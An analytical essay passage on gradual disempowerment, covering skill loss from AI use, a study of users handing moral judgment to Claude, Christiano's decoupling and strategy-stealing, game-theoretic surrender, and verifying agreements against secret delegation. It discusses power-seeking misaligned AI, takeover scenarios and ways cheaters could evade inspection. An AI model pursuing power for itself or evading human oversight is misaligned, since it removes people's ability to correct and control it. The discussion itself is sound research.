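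In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions, together with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from a model, not from observed institutions. Amdahl's law makes it plausible that slower human deliberation will be bypassed, but the claim that bypassed institutions lose the ability to deliberate needs separate evidence.

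*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects evidence that using AI can weaken other skills. After 12 weeks of using AI, doctors examining patients' bowels without it found precancerous growths at a rate 21 per cent lower than before. Students who had been given unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than other students on an exam taken without it. The paper's mathematical model assumes that skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. In the model, average human skill stays above 80 per cent of its maximum while AI performs below 80 per cent of expert level, but drops to 16 per cent once AI reaches 90 per cent.

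That sudden collapse is much less certain than the loss of particular skills. For each profession, Park and colleagues adjusted one number in the model to match one measurement, so the model was guaranteed to fit. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption to represent delegation, but scores may have fallen for other reasons.

None of these measurements concerns value judgments. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Who's in Charge?* that people can lose a skill without being disempowered, as when sailors with satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. But deliberation is harder to replace if people need it to work out what they want.

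Regular practice might preserve people's skill with little extra work. In Park and colleagues' simulation, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves 92 per cent more skill than the baseline. The agency with 20 reviewers and 3,000 cases a day could just manage this, since 20 per cent is 600 cases and its reviewers can handle 720. Sahoo also recommends protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation on major decisions, and accepts that this is inefficient. But under strong competitive pressure, an institution would be tempted to cut this regular practice first.

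### Value judgments in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for early signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

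The researchers could not see users' real values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. For value judgments, "severe" meant that a user systematically handed moral judgment to Claude, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 2,100 had severe potential for distorted value judgments, and about 1 in 70 had mild potential. Severe potential for false beliefs was more common, at 1 in 1,300, and for distorted actions less common, at 1 in 6,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations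 a day, 1 in 2,100 would be about 48,000 a day.

Users usually asked for these verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and rarely disputed the answer. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common in that sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether behaviour had changed or different people were giving ratings.

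In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user had made a distorted value judgment. They relied on signs such as regret within the same conversation, which someone who had fully adopted Claude's values would have no reason to show. The study therefore shows that some people willingly delegate moral questions, but not that this has changed their values. It also covers only one company's consumer product, used mostly outside the competitive settings that matter for premise 4.

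The paper also hypothesizes that before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. Suppose a charity's staff use AI to assess grant applications and handle five times as many as a rival charity, but gradually adopt the AI's preference for results that are easy to count. Donors move to the faster charity, so a larger share of the money is spent according to the AI's priorities, even though people still sign every grant. The study did not compare such teams with people working alone. The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, in which AI facilitators appeared to shift donations by a few percentage points, suggests one way to test the idea.

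### Democracy as a product of competition

Competition may also have helped give ordinary people political power. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked on both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the Claude study, made this argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. In his account, democracy spread because schooling and political rights made people better soldiers and more productive workers, which gave their country an advantage over its rivals. If AI does the producing and the fighting, that advantage disappears. Millions of unemployed citizens with time to protest would then look like a burden, and governments that restricted their freedom might do better than those that did not. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight but fail to provide it because of competitive pressure.

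This history also gives some reason for hope. Elections, parliaments and independent courts are slow, yet by Duvenaud's own account countries that had them outcompeted others. Automation would remove that advantage if it came from citizens' work and military service. But some of it could remain if it came partly from making better decisions because critics could expose mistakes and losers accepted the result.

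These explanations are hard to separate historically, as successful democracies usually had both of the proposed causes. Rentier states are evidence for Duvenaud's explanation, since their governments need citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to citizens. Norway is a counterexample because it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Institutions can therefore outlast at least some of the pressures that produced them.

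### Whether aligned AI would judge better

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good for people. People are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and refusing to hand over control to something better could be a grave mistake. This is a serious objection to treating every delegation as a loss, because a patient wrongly refused treatment gains little from knowing that a human made the mistake.

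One reply, from Heidari and Mohseni, is that human direction provides an independent check as long as nobody can confirm that the AI is reliable. Kulveit and colleagues give another, which applies even if every system follows its instructions. Suppose ten insurers each tell an AI system to cut costs within the law, but none tells its system to protect patients. Even if all ten systems obey, together they might deny claims in a pattern that most patients, and perhaps most of the insurers' executives, would reject.

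Competition also favors the AI that helps its owner win, which may not be the one with the best judgment. Users in the Claude study, for example, tended to give good ratings to conversations in which they might be giving up their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. The model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged answers that might lead users to give up their judgment, so the effect of user ratings on future systems depends partly on what developers choose to reward.

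*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for long. Developers would put millions of capable AI systems to work on the remaining alignment problems. The systems would either solve those problems or prove so badly misaligned that an AI takeover became the main danger. The paper allows for an exception, in which people know how to build truthful AI that serves human interests but choose not to. Competitive pressure could lead them to make that choice.

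### Whether people would notice and respond

According to the same notes, societies could deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and they could use powerful AI to help. Working on it now might therefore be less useful than working on sudden dangers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) similarly criticizes the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but little that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and political movements. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ,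 which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

Resistance does not always succeed, however. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because studios needed their work, and automation removes that kind of leverage. Strikers also need a visible grievance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control of military systems might go undetected until people have already ceded authority. When humans approve decisions in name only, such reductions are more likely to go undetected, because the records still show a human decision.

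*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment can be hard for the people it affects to notice. People judge a culture by preferences that the culture helped to form, so if AI changes those preferences, people may experience the change as wanting something else. This is possible but difficult to test. If protest were taken as evidence that people were still free, and silence as evidence that AI had captured them, no behaviour could count against the theory. Researchers would need independent evidence, such as an experiment comparing people who used AI for moral advice for a year with people who did not.

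In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that "gradual" could mean only a few years, and that people could lose any realistic way to reverse the process well before the worst harm occurs. If so, a legislature that took 20 years to respond, as American authorities did with kidney allocation, might act too late.

Public deliberation may also have been weak before AI arrived, in which case the theory exaggerates what people have to lose. Cigna's doctors signed claim denials in seconds using simple software. The share of American adults with very low literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people fairly well, and Mowshowitz thinks they often serve people badly. Delegation should therefore be compared with deliberation as it really happens. But weak deliberation also makes a response less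 likely, because the public has less capacity to notice the problem and reverse it.

### Owners, voters and the power to reverse

People will still own the AI systems and hold political office. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when human wages disappear, income will flow to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. Only a few dozen people head the leading states and companies. They would have truthful AI to warn them, and they meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The same notes estimate that a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

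This is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for most voters. Their influence could disappear while a few owners kept theirs, and for those voters the result could be much the same as if everyone had lost power.

Owners may also keep their wealth by letting AI make as much money as possible with no oversight. They would still receive the profits but no longer decide what the business does to earn them. Mowshowitz expects this to become normal, because owners who keep checking the AI's decisions will lose to owners who don't. The loss of control would be lasting only if owners could no longer step in, or if stepping in cost so much that they never did.

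Duvenaud compares future owners to kings who became figureheads and to the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. These cases show that formal ownership does not guarantee lasting control. But the kings and aristocrats lost power to other people, who wanted it for themselves, and obedient AI might have no such ambition. Duvenaud himself also says the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms.

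### Whether reversible delegations add up to an irreversible one

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state that delegation permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. People can still take decisions back as long as they keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

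People may be able to reverse any one delegation but find it hard to reverse all of them at once, just as a bank can repay any one depositor but not all of them on the same day. Suppose an agency used to make 20 kinds of decision, with ten experienced reviewers for each. It delegates all of these decisions to AI and keeps 20 reviewers. It can take back any two kinds at once, but taking back all 20 requires 200 reviewers. If each reviewer can train two more a year, who can then train others, the agency has 60 after one year, 180 after two and more than the 200 it needs during the third. If it had kept only two reviewers, it would need a little over four years. If it had kept none, it would have to find teachers elsewhere.

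Park and colleagues' equation has a similar property. If people stopped delegating completely, they would take about 3.4 times as long to reach half of the maximum skill from no skill as from 20 per cent. Recovery would be slow but possible, and whether it takes years or centuries depends on how quickly people learn.

Competition can keep people from taking back value judgments even when they have the skill to make them. In the two-rival game, a side that took back its judgments alone would be worse off, but both sides would be better off if they did so together. The delegation would last as long as the rivals failed to cooperate, unless people could keep the outcome of their deliberation separate from the contest.

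Many small delegations would permanently disempower people only if people became unable or unwilling to take the important decisions back, and stayed that way in every country that could lead a recovery. A single large country with practised officials, working courts and enough power to resist its rivals could preserve the skills needed to make these decisions and show others how to restore them. The loss would therefore be permanent only if competition eliminated every such country or led it to delegate too, which neither the historical cases nor the simulations establish.

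Institutions could measure whether they are moving in that direction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. An agency could test this by having people decide one class of cases without AI for a month each year, and recording the delay, the cost and the number of decisions they changed. If the exercise became slower and more expensive every year, or the agency kept cancelling it because it would fall too far behind, the delegation would be getting harder to reverse.

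## Letting AI compete while people deliberate

People could take value judgments back from AI, and spend years on them, if they did not lose influence by being slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using AI to make this possible. He wants to decouple deliberation from competition, so that the outcome of people's deliberation does not depend on who is winning the competition.

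Christiano's example is two rivals, Alice and Bob, who do not yet know what they ultimately want. Without AI, they could compete first and deliberate later, but years of competing would change them both. With aligned AI, which does what its user intends, each can let an AI system compete for them. Alice's system makes money, fights wars if it has to and keeps her safe, while she learns, argues and changes her mind. Once she knows what she wants, she tells the system how to use the influence it has gained. Christiano expects AI to become so much better at competing that Alice's own efforts would hardly matter, so she would lose little by spending her time on deliberation.

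People would then still decide which ends to pursue, even after machines took over the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), expects human labour to become uncompetitive at almost everything, but thinks human values could still direct the machines that replace it, much as a parent might hire a security guard to protect their children. If so, premise 3, that delay can put someone far enough behind to lose, would not apply to questions about ultimate ends. Alice's system, for example, can keep earning at full speed during the ten years she takes to decide what to use the money for.

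### Pausing competition

Alice and Bob could instead agree to stop competing until they have finished deliberating. Christiano treats such a pause as a special case of decoupling. He considers it difficult because they would have to stop not only fighting but also any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. A pause also changes the balance of power. If it made AI less valuable, for instance, whoever led in AI would have a reason to oppose it.

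The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the "long reflection". The Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, defined it as a period of perhaps thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before making irreversible decisions, such as whether to spread to the stars (quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*). *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites suggested lengths of up to millions of years. According to the entry, the philosopher Toby Ord places this period after humanity has drastically reduced the risk of its own destruction and before it fulfils its potential.

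Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, objects in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that people would get used to a static world of discussion. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, small groups could veto every attempt and it might never end. The forum entry also reports the objection that making humanity safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions. A world government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might be impossible to remove, and whether to create one is the kind of question the reflection was supposed to answer.

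These objections are strong against a complete halt. But *For A Deep Reflection* says that Ord did not intend an exact proposal and that freezing progress for 1,000 years is untenable. It proposes only that people reflect before they transform the universe. Hanson accepts that societies might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how many areas and for how long.

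Decoupling does not require anyone to stop, so Christiano sees it as a stopgap while a pause is not feasible. He also has a much shorter period in mind, at least ten years and perhaps a generation, and he is not sure that people will get even that. He thinks humanity as a whole would lose little by waiting, and guesses that each year's delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the value, so 1,000 years would lose a millionth. But if Alice waits while Bob does not, she could lose her entire share. Christiano's best guess, which he does not consider very likely, is that people will make quick agreements to protect those who deliberate slowly from a large competitive loss. Decoupling would then depend on a deal between rivals as well as on good AI.

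### The strategy-stealing assumption

Without such a deal, Alice's AI has to compete as well as an AI that has no user to wait for. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out the claim this depends on, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if it can serve almost any goal, as money, energy and knowledge can. If the assumption holds, people who control 99 per cent of the world's resources and have aligned AI should keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

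The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. This argument doesn't require anyone to watch or copy an opponent. Similarly, Christiano expects Alice's AI to find its strategy by the same kind of planning its rivals use, not by spying on them.

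The proof does not apply to the real world, where there are many players, they do not take turns, and some moves harm everyone. The case for the assumption is that very different goals require similar first steps. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible and an AI that works for Alice both need energy, computers and protection from attack. Pension funds rely on the same fact when they invest a 30-year-old's savings without knowing whether she will spend them on travel or on her grandchildren. In the comments on his essay, Christiano says that a natural strategy for an AI is to get into a good position and then "ask the user later". He adds that even if the AI understood nothing about its user, it should do no worse than an AI looking for a strategy that serves many different long-term goals.

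Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has debated these ideas with Christiano for years, replied that an AI that respects people's mistakes will lose to one that does not. If Alice told her AI to start a car company because she had heard that car companies were profitable, she might go bankrupt. Christiano answered that he had broader instructions in mind, such as to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. With such instructions, Alice's poor business sense no longer matters, but the broader they are, the more decisions about how to make the money she leaves to the AI.

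### Strategies that people cannot copy

Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail, and several are worse for people who deliberate slowly. The most obvious is that alignment fails. Alice's best way to compete might be to build an AI that seeks power for itself and would eventually compete with her. Her deliberation would then have little effect on the future, even if she reached wise conclusions.

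Some goals are also easier to pursue than others. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's essay, notes that people can more easily build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and can more easily coordinate around simple goals. A company can measure its profit more easily than it can measure whether it has made its customers' lives better, so those who want only profit would gain influence faster. Decoupling avoids part of this problem, because Alice can give her system the same goal of profit until she knows what else she wants. She still has to check that she could redirect the company, which is harder than measuring its profit.

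People also have to stay alive and sane while they deliberate. An AI with a fixed goal can pursue it after every human has died, but Alice's system must keep her fed, healthy and safe from weapons that would not harm a machine. It may also have to protect her from manipulation. In a bad enough conflict, she might have to live in a sealed shelter with almost no outside contact, where she would lose the conversations her deliberation depends on.

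Carlsmith adds that agents who reflect less may have an advantage, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A comment on his talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, in which anyone who stopped to think would fall behind. Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival that values only growth and consuming resources, which he compares to a locust. Alice and a paperclip maker could agree not to waste resources on a race, since both want to use them later, but she could not make that agreement with a locust, which is happy to burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

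Carlsmith concedes that he is choosing the most awkward rival he can imagine. Such a rival need not exist, and how much it would win depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One commenter puts the chance that defence is easier at about 80 per cent, and the expected loss from leaving "locusts" unrestrained at about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to stop such agents from arising or growing powerful. He calls that prospect scary too, because anyone with enough power to do it could also become a tyrant.

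Even if the assumption holds, it only lets people keep roughly the share of influence they start with, and most individuals start with much less than a large company. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply from one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, predicts that the gap will widen. Someone who sues a large company today faces human lawyers and can sometimes outsmart them. If both sides used AI, the company could pay for a stronger model and let it think for longer. The company's many AI systems could also work closely together, while a million individuals' AI systems would have a million different goals. The post supports personal AI representatives but says that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. One commenter replies that individuals' AI systems might coordinate much better than human negotiators do.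 The post acknowledges that nobody yet has a good theory of how AI systems of unequal ability would bargain.

### A game in which the cautious side surrenders

Strategy-stealing is most convincing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Wei Dai uses a small game to show how it can fail when both sides can lose. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual loss at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

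A moves first and has a button. If A presses it, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. A can also surrender, which lets B win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, with a 60 per cent chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

A's best move depends on what B would do with the button. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will therefore press if it gets the button. Knowing this, A can work out what each of its own options is worth.

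| A's move | What follows | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 60 per cent chance that A wins | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses, with a 60 per cent chance of winning | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

A surrenders, although it moves first and has the same button. B gets everything it wants without anyone pressing the button or destroying any value. A loses because it cares what happens if B wins. If it valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button. A cannot copy B's strategy because it works only for a player willing to risk mutual destruction.

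The result depends on how dangerous the button is. If pressing it succeeded less than half the time, B would pass too, and both sides would have an equal chance. If it succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, A would press it. A surrenders only when the chance of success is between one half and two-thirds. The game therefore shows that caution is sometimes a disadvantage. But someone still deliberating about what matters has good reason to avoid destroying everything, so Alice could easily be in A's position.

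Defenders of the assumption reply that once people have solved alignment, the contest for long-run resources is nearly zero-sum. Wei Dai disagrees, because rivals can waste resources in a race. In another of his examples, two players each own half of one galaxy and spend part of their share competing for a second, which is divided in proportion to their spending. Each does best by spending half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they could have done without spending anything, and have wasted a quarter of their combined resources. His critics doubt that a real race would be so wasteful, since a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources might be enough to send probes at nearly the maximum speed. Unlike A's surrender, this waste hurts both sides, so both have a reason to agree to prevent it.

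### Persuasion and bargaining

Persuasion can be part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs to talk to Bob because he knows things she does not and they have disagreements to resolve. But Bob can also use the conversation to mislead her. If he succeeds, he does not need to defeat her AI, because she will tell it to do what he wants. This risk gives each of them a reason to become smarter quickly, perhaps by relying on AI they do not trust, even if both would rather take their time.

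Christiano expects decoupling deliberation from competition to be messy and does not think it can be complete. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time, but they would learn less from each other, and either might have become hostile by the time they met again. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, but somebody would have to define manipulation. Wei Dai complained that almost nobody was working on that.

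The balance of power can also shift before two sides reach an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of ending up with 90 per cent of the world's wealth while the other gets 10 per cent. Before they know who will win, both might gladly promise to leave the loser 30 per cent, since each would still expect 50 per cent on average and would run less risk. If they are still talking when it becomes clear that Alice has won, the same promise would cost her 20 per cent of the world's wealth. Slow deliberation can therefore prevent a fair agreement even when both sides are sincere.

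Christiano says he has no real answer to this, although it worries him less than persuasion does. He suggests that Alice and Bob could quickly make a minimal agreement to avoid learning who is winning until they have reached a better agreement. He also suggests they could agree to divide everything later according to a careful prediction of what they would have settled on if they hadn't known who was winning. The first would be hard for anyone who has to live in the world the competition is changing. The second would require far better predictions of human judgment than current language models can make.

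### Whether people think well without competition

Competition can also improve deliberation, because communities that think badly can lose resources. If resources never depended on how people deliberate, a community that reasoned terribly would keep its share forever and might spend it on something absurd. Christiano finds losing this check scary, though he still favours decoupling on balance.

Wei Dai is more pessimistic. He suspects that good habits of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely because societies with those habits conquered others, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or become richer. Without such pressure, ideas about what counts as a good argument might drift like fashions in clothing. People also argue partly to win status and allies, and he asks what would motivate them to think carefully if AI did their competing for them. Christiano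 replies that there is little evidence of permanent decline, and that many historical declines seem to have depended on insecure property and threats of violence, which decoupling is supposed to remove.

Wei Dai guesses that humanity will lose more than half of the future's potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guesses that it will lose about 10 per cent to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He thinks competition might prevent half of the easier mistakes and few of the harder ones, so by his figures, giving up competitive discipline would lose about 5 per cent of the future's potential value. Even very bad deliberation is a reason to keep competition only if competition would correct people's mistakes without doing more harm than it prevents.

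Christiano would like to keep some of the discipline without most of the danger. For instance, states could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. He also favours limits on some binding commitments that AI could make possible. If Alice ordered her system to enforce her present beliefs forever, neither she nor anyone else could correct them.

### Value questions that cannot wait

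The hardest problem for decoupling is that competing raises value questions of its own. Alice can decide after a war what to do with the territory her AI has won, but her AI has to decide during the war how many bystanders to endanger. Telling it to gain as much flexible influence as possible does not avoid this value judgment, because a bystander's life would then count only to the extent that losing it would reduce Alice's influence.

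An example with invented numbers shows how closely the two questions are connected. Suppose a careful campaign would give Alice a 50 per cent chance of victory and kill 100 bystanders, while a ruthless one would give her a 60 per cent chance and kill 1,000. The ruthless campaign would kill 900 more people. If she would use victory to save 20,000 people whom Bob would not save, the extra ten percentage points would save 2,000 lives on average, more than enough to offset those deaths. If she would save only 5,000, they would save 500, which is too few. The campaigns are equal if she would save 9,000. Even if Alice cares only about the number of lives, her AI cannot choose between the campaigns without knowing what she wants victory for, which she had planned to decide later.

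A value question can wait if the answer would not change what the AI should do next and if waiting would not make any of the possible answers impossible to act on. Many questions do not meet both conditions.

| Value question | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What to spend accumulated wealth on | Mostly | Wealth can serve many goals later |
| How to share the gains with rivals | At a price | Bargaining power shifts in the meantime |
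| Whether to settle other stars | Only if rivals also wait | Others may take them first |
| How many bystanders to endanger | No | Nobody can bring back the dead |
| Whether to lie to a rival or threaten mutual destruction | No | The AI needs an answer before its next move |
| Whether to use AI systems that might suffer | No | The suffering would happen during the contest |
| How much to spend on people who need help now | No | Some would die before the decision |

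Wei Dai suggested in the comments on Christiano's essay that the most efficient way to gain resources might involve huge numbers of suffering computer programs, which an AI that did not care about their suffering could use freely. The AI might choose such a strategy because a kinder rival would refuse to copy it. Christiano was unsure whether anyone could do this deliberately. But refusing cruel methods is already a familiar disadvantage in war and business, so the problem does not depend on whether software can suffer.

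Alice could try to settle these questions before the contest starts, but rules set in advance cover only the situations their writers foresee. In a discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter predicted that competition would keep producing stranger situations as rivals looked for moves their opponents had not considered. In some of these, Alice might have no relevant intention for her system to follow, so it would have to ask her, and she would have to deliberate during the contest. The commenter expected such requests to overwhelm people quickly.

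She could also give her AI a cautious default, such as never to endanger bystanders knowingly, and relax it later if her deliberation supported that. She still makes the value judgment herself, but a less scrupulous rival gains on her for as long as the default is in place. Suppose she and Bob start as equals and her caution reduces her strength relative to his by 2 per cent each year. After 20 years she has 40 per cent of their combined strength instead of half, and after a century she has about 12 per cent. If the reduction is only 0.1 per cent a year, she still has more than 47 per cent after a century. She may therefore be able to deliberate for a generation without falling far behind if restraint weakens her only slightly, but not if ruthlessness brings a large advantage.

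If people neither settle such questions in advance nor answer them as they arise, the AI's own dispositions will determine the answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to popularise the long reflection, said he expects people to hand over growing shares of society to AI decision-makers with a lot of discretion. He said a handful of companies currently decide how the systems will use that discretion, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that only a handful of people within those companies may be deciding. If Alice and Bob postpone their own deliberation, they might find that a few employees of an AI company have already made many of the value judgments for both of them.

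Decoupling therefore works best for questions about ultimate ends, where a late answer is still useful, and much less well for questions about how to compete. Better AI could make questions about ends easier to postpone without doing the same for questions about how to compete. Reducing the competitive disadvantage of restraint would help with the latter, and that disadvantage depends largely on whether Bob accepts the same limits.

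## Agreements and market rules that remove the reward for speed

If Alice and Bob both promised to let people make the value judgments in their contest, each could gain by secretly breaking the promise while the other kept it. Premise 5, that neither law nor agreement stops delegation, is most plausible between rivals like these, because no court can force a great power to comply. An agreement could still hold if each side would discover the other's cheating soon enough to make it unprofitable. The rivals, or someone with authority over them, could also change the contest so that deciding faster brings little advantage.

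### Catching a cheat in time

In the two-rival game, both sides do better if both keep deliberating, but each is tempted to delegate. Suppose they agree to deliberate and one of them secretly delegates from the start. The other finds out after a fraction *f* of the contest and then delegates too. Until that moment the cheater wins the prize *V* at the rate *p*, and afterwards the two sides share what is left equally. The cheater suffers the harm *e* from the AI's bad judgments throughout, so it gets

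*fpV* + (1 − *f*)*V*/2 − *e*

Keeping the agreement would have given it *V*/2. Cheating therefore pays only when

*f*(*p* − ½)*V* > *e*

With *V* at 100, *p* at 0.7 and *e* at 10, the left side is 20*f*, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than half the contest. The table assumes that bad judgments harm the rival only while it delegates.

| Rival finds out after | Cheater gets | Rival gets |
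|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the contest | 45 | 37.5 |
| Half | 50 | 35 |
| Three-quarters | 55 | 32.5 |
| Never | 60 | 30 |

The threat to respond in kind is believable, because once one side has delegated, the other does better by delegating too. But the cheater finishes ahead of its rival in every row. A state that mainly wants to be stronger than its rival would therefore cheat even if it expected to be caught early and end up with less than 50.

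The rival has less time to catch a cheat as speed becomes more valuable. At *p* = 0.9, it has to notice within the first quarter. If outsiders bear 6 of the 10 points of harm, it has to notice within the first fifth even at *p* = 0.7.

The fraction *f* measures how much of the prize the rivals have already decided, which may differ from the fraction of time that has passed. The American campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, but it killed the country's supreme leader on the first day. If the opening hours settle most of a war, an inspector who reports on the second day is too late to affect most of the outcome.

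Unreliable inspection also weakens an agreement. Suppose inspectors miss some cheats entirely and catch the rest a quarter of the way through. With the original numbers, they must catch more than two in three for cheating to leave a side worse off on average. They must also avoid false alarms, because a side that wrongly believes its rival has cheated will delegate in response and end the agreement.

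### What an inspector can see

Arms inspectors have solved difficult detection problems before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts developed equipment that could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off, without disrupting operations much, and any trained expert could check the measurement against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives this example and argues that AI has no equivalent, because methods for reading the inner workings of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

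Verifying that a person made a value judgment is harder still, because even a perfect inspection of the AI would not show what the officer using it did. An inspector can see that the officer signed the order, and perhaps how long the file was open, but not whether the officer thought hard about the order.

Outsiders can sometimes prove that nobody deliberated. Suppose satellites show 5,000 strikes in a day and inspectors know that only 50 officers may approve them. If each officer works eight hours, they have 24,000 minutes in total, or less than five minutes per strike. With 1,000 officers, they would have 96 minutes per strike, but that would show only that they could have deliberated, not that they did. Courts face the same limit when they review decisions like those of Cigna's doctors.

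Reaction times may be more useful. If a ship crosses a line that both sides are watching and a missile hits it two seconds later, no person considered that case. A cheater could program its system to wait half an hour so that it looked human, but it would then lose the speed it had cheated to gain. Rivals might therefore find it easier to agree on a minimum waiting time than on deliberation. An AI system would still have an advantage in capacity, since it could decide thousands of cases in half an hour while an officer considered three. A waiting time also could not apply to defence against an incoming missile.

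Inspectors could learn more from records of what each reviewer read, asked and rejected. But these records would also reveal targets and intelligence sources, so no state at war would show them to its enemy. Sharing them after the war makes *f* equal to 1, which is too late for that war. Still, the prospect of exposure might restrain a state that expected to need allies or agreements later.

The same paper suggests starting with confidence-building measures, a Cold War method of reducing risk through openness and cooperation without agreed limits. For example, two militaries could tell each other how many people review targets and how they train the reviewers. This would not catch a military determined to cheat, but it could help in the stag hunt, where each side delegates only because it suspects the other will. Negotiators also have less time than they had with nuclear weapons, because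 private companies lead AI development and the technology may change before a treaty is ready. Nuclear limits have also weakened, because New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Trading races that last ten millionths of a second

In high-speed trading, someone could remove the reward for speed without inspecting anyone. People on trading floors handled most financial transactions until the 1990s and early 2000s, and computers have since replaced them almost entirely. Each firm has to buy speed because the others do, and this incentive resembles the pressure to let AI make value judgments. But the trading programs don't make value judgments that anyone wanted to reserve for people. Automation also made trading cheaper on the whole, so it is a poor example of people losing something by delegating.

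A dealer on an exchange posts a price at which it will buy a share and a slightly higher one at which it will sell. When news changes what the share is worth, those prices are out of date. The dealer sends a message to cancel them, while other firms send messages to trade at the old prices, a practice traders call sniping. Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so the fastest firm wins. The news is often a price change in another market. If futures on the S&P 500 share index rise in Chicago, funds that track the same index will be worth more in New York moments later.

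*The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) describes the spending on these races. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Faster links soon made it obsolete.

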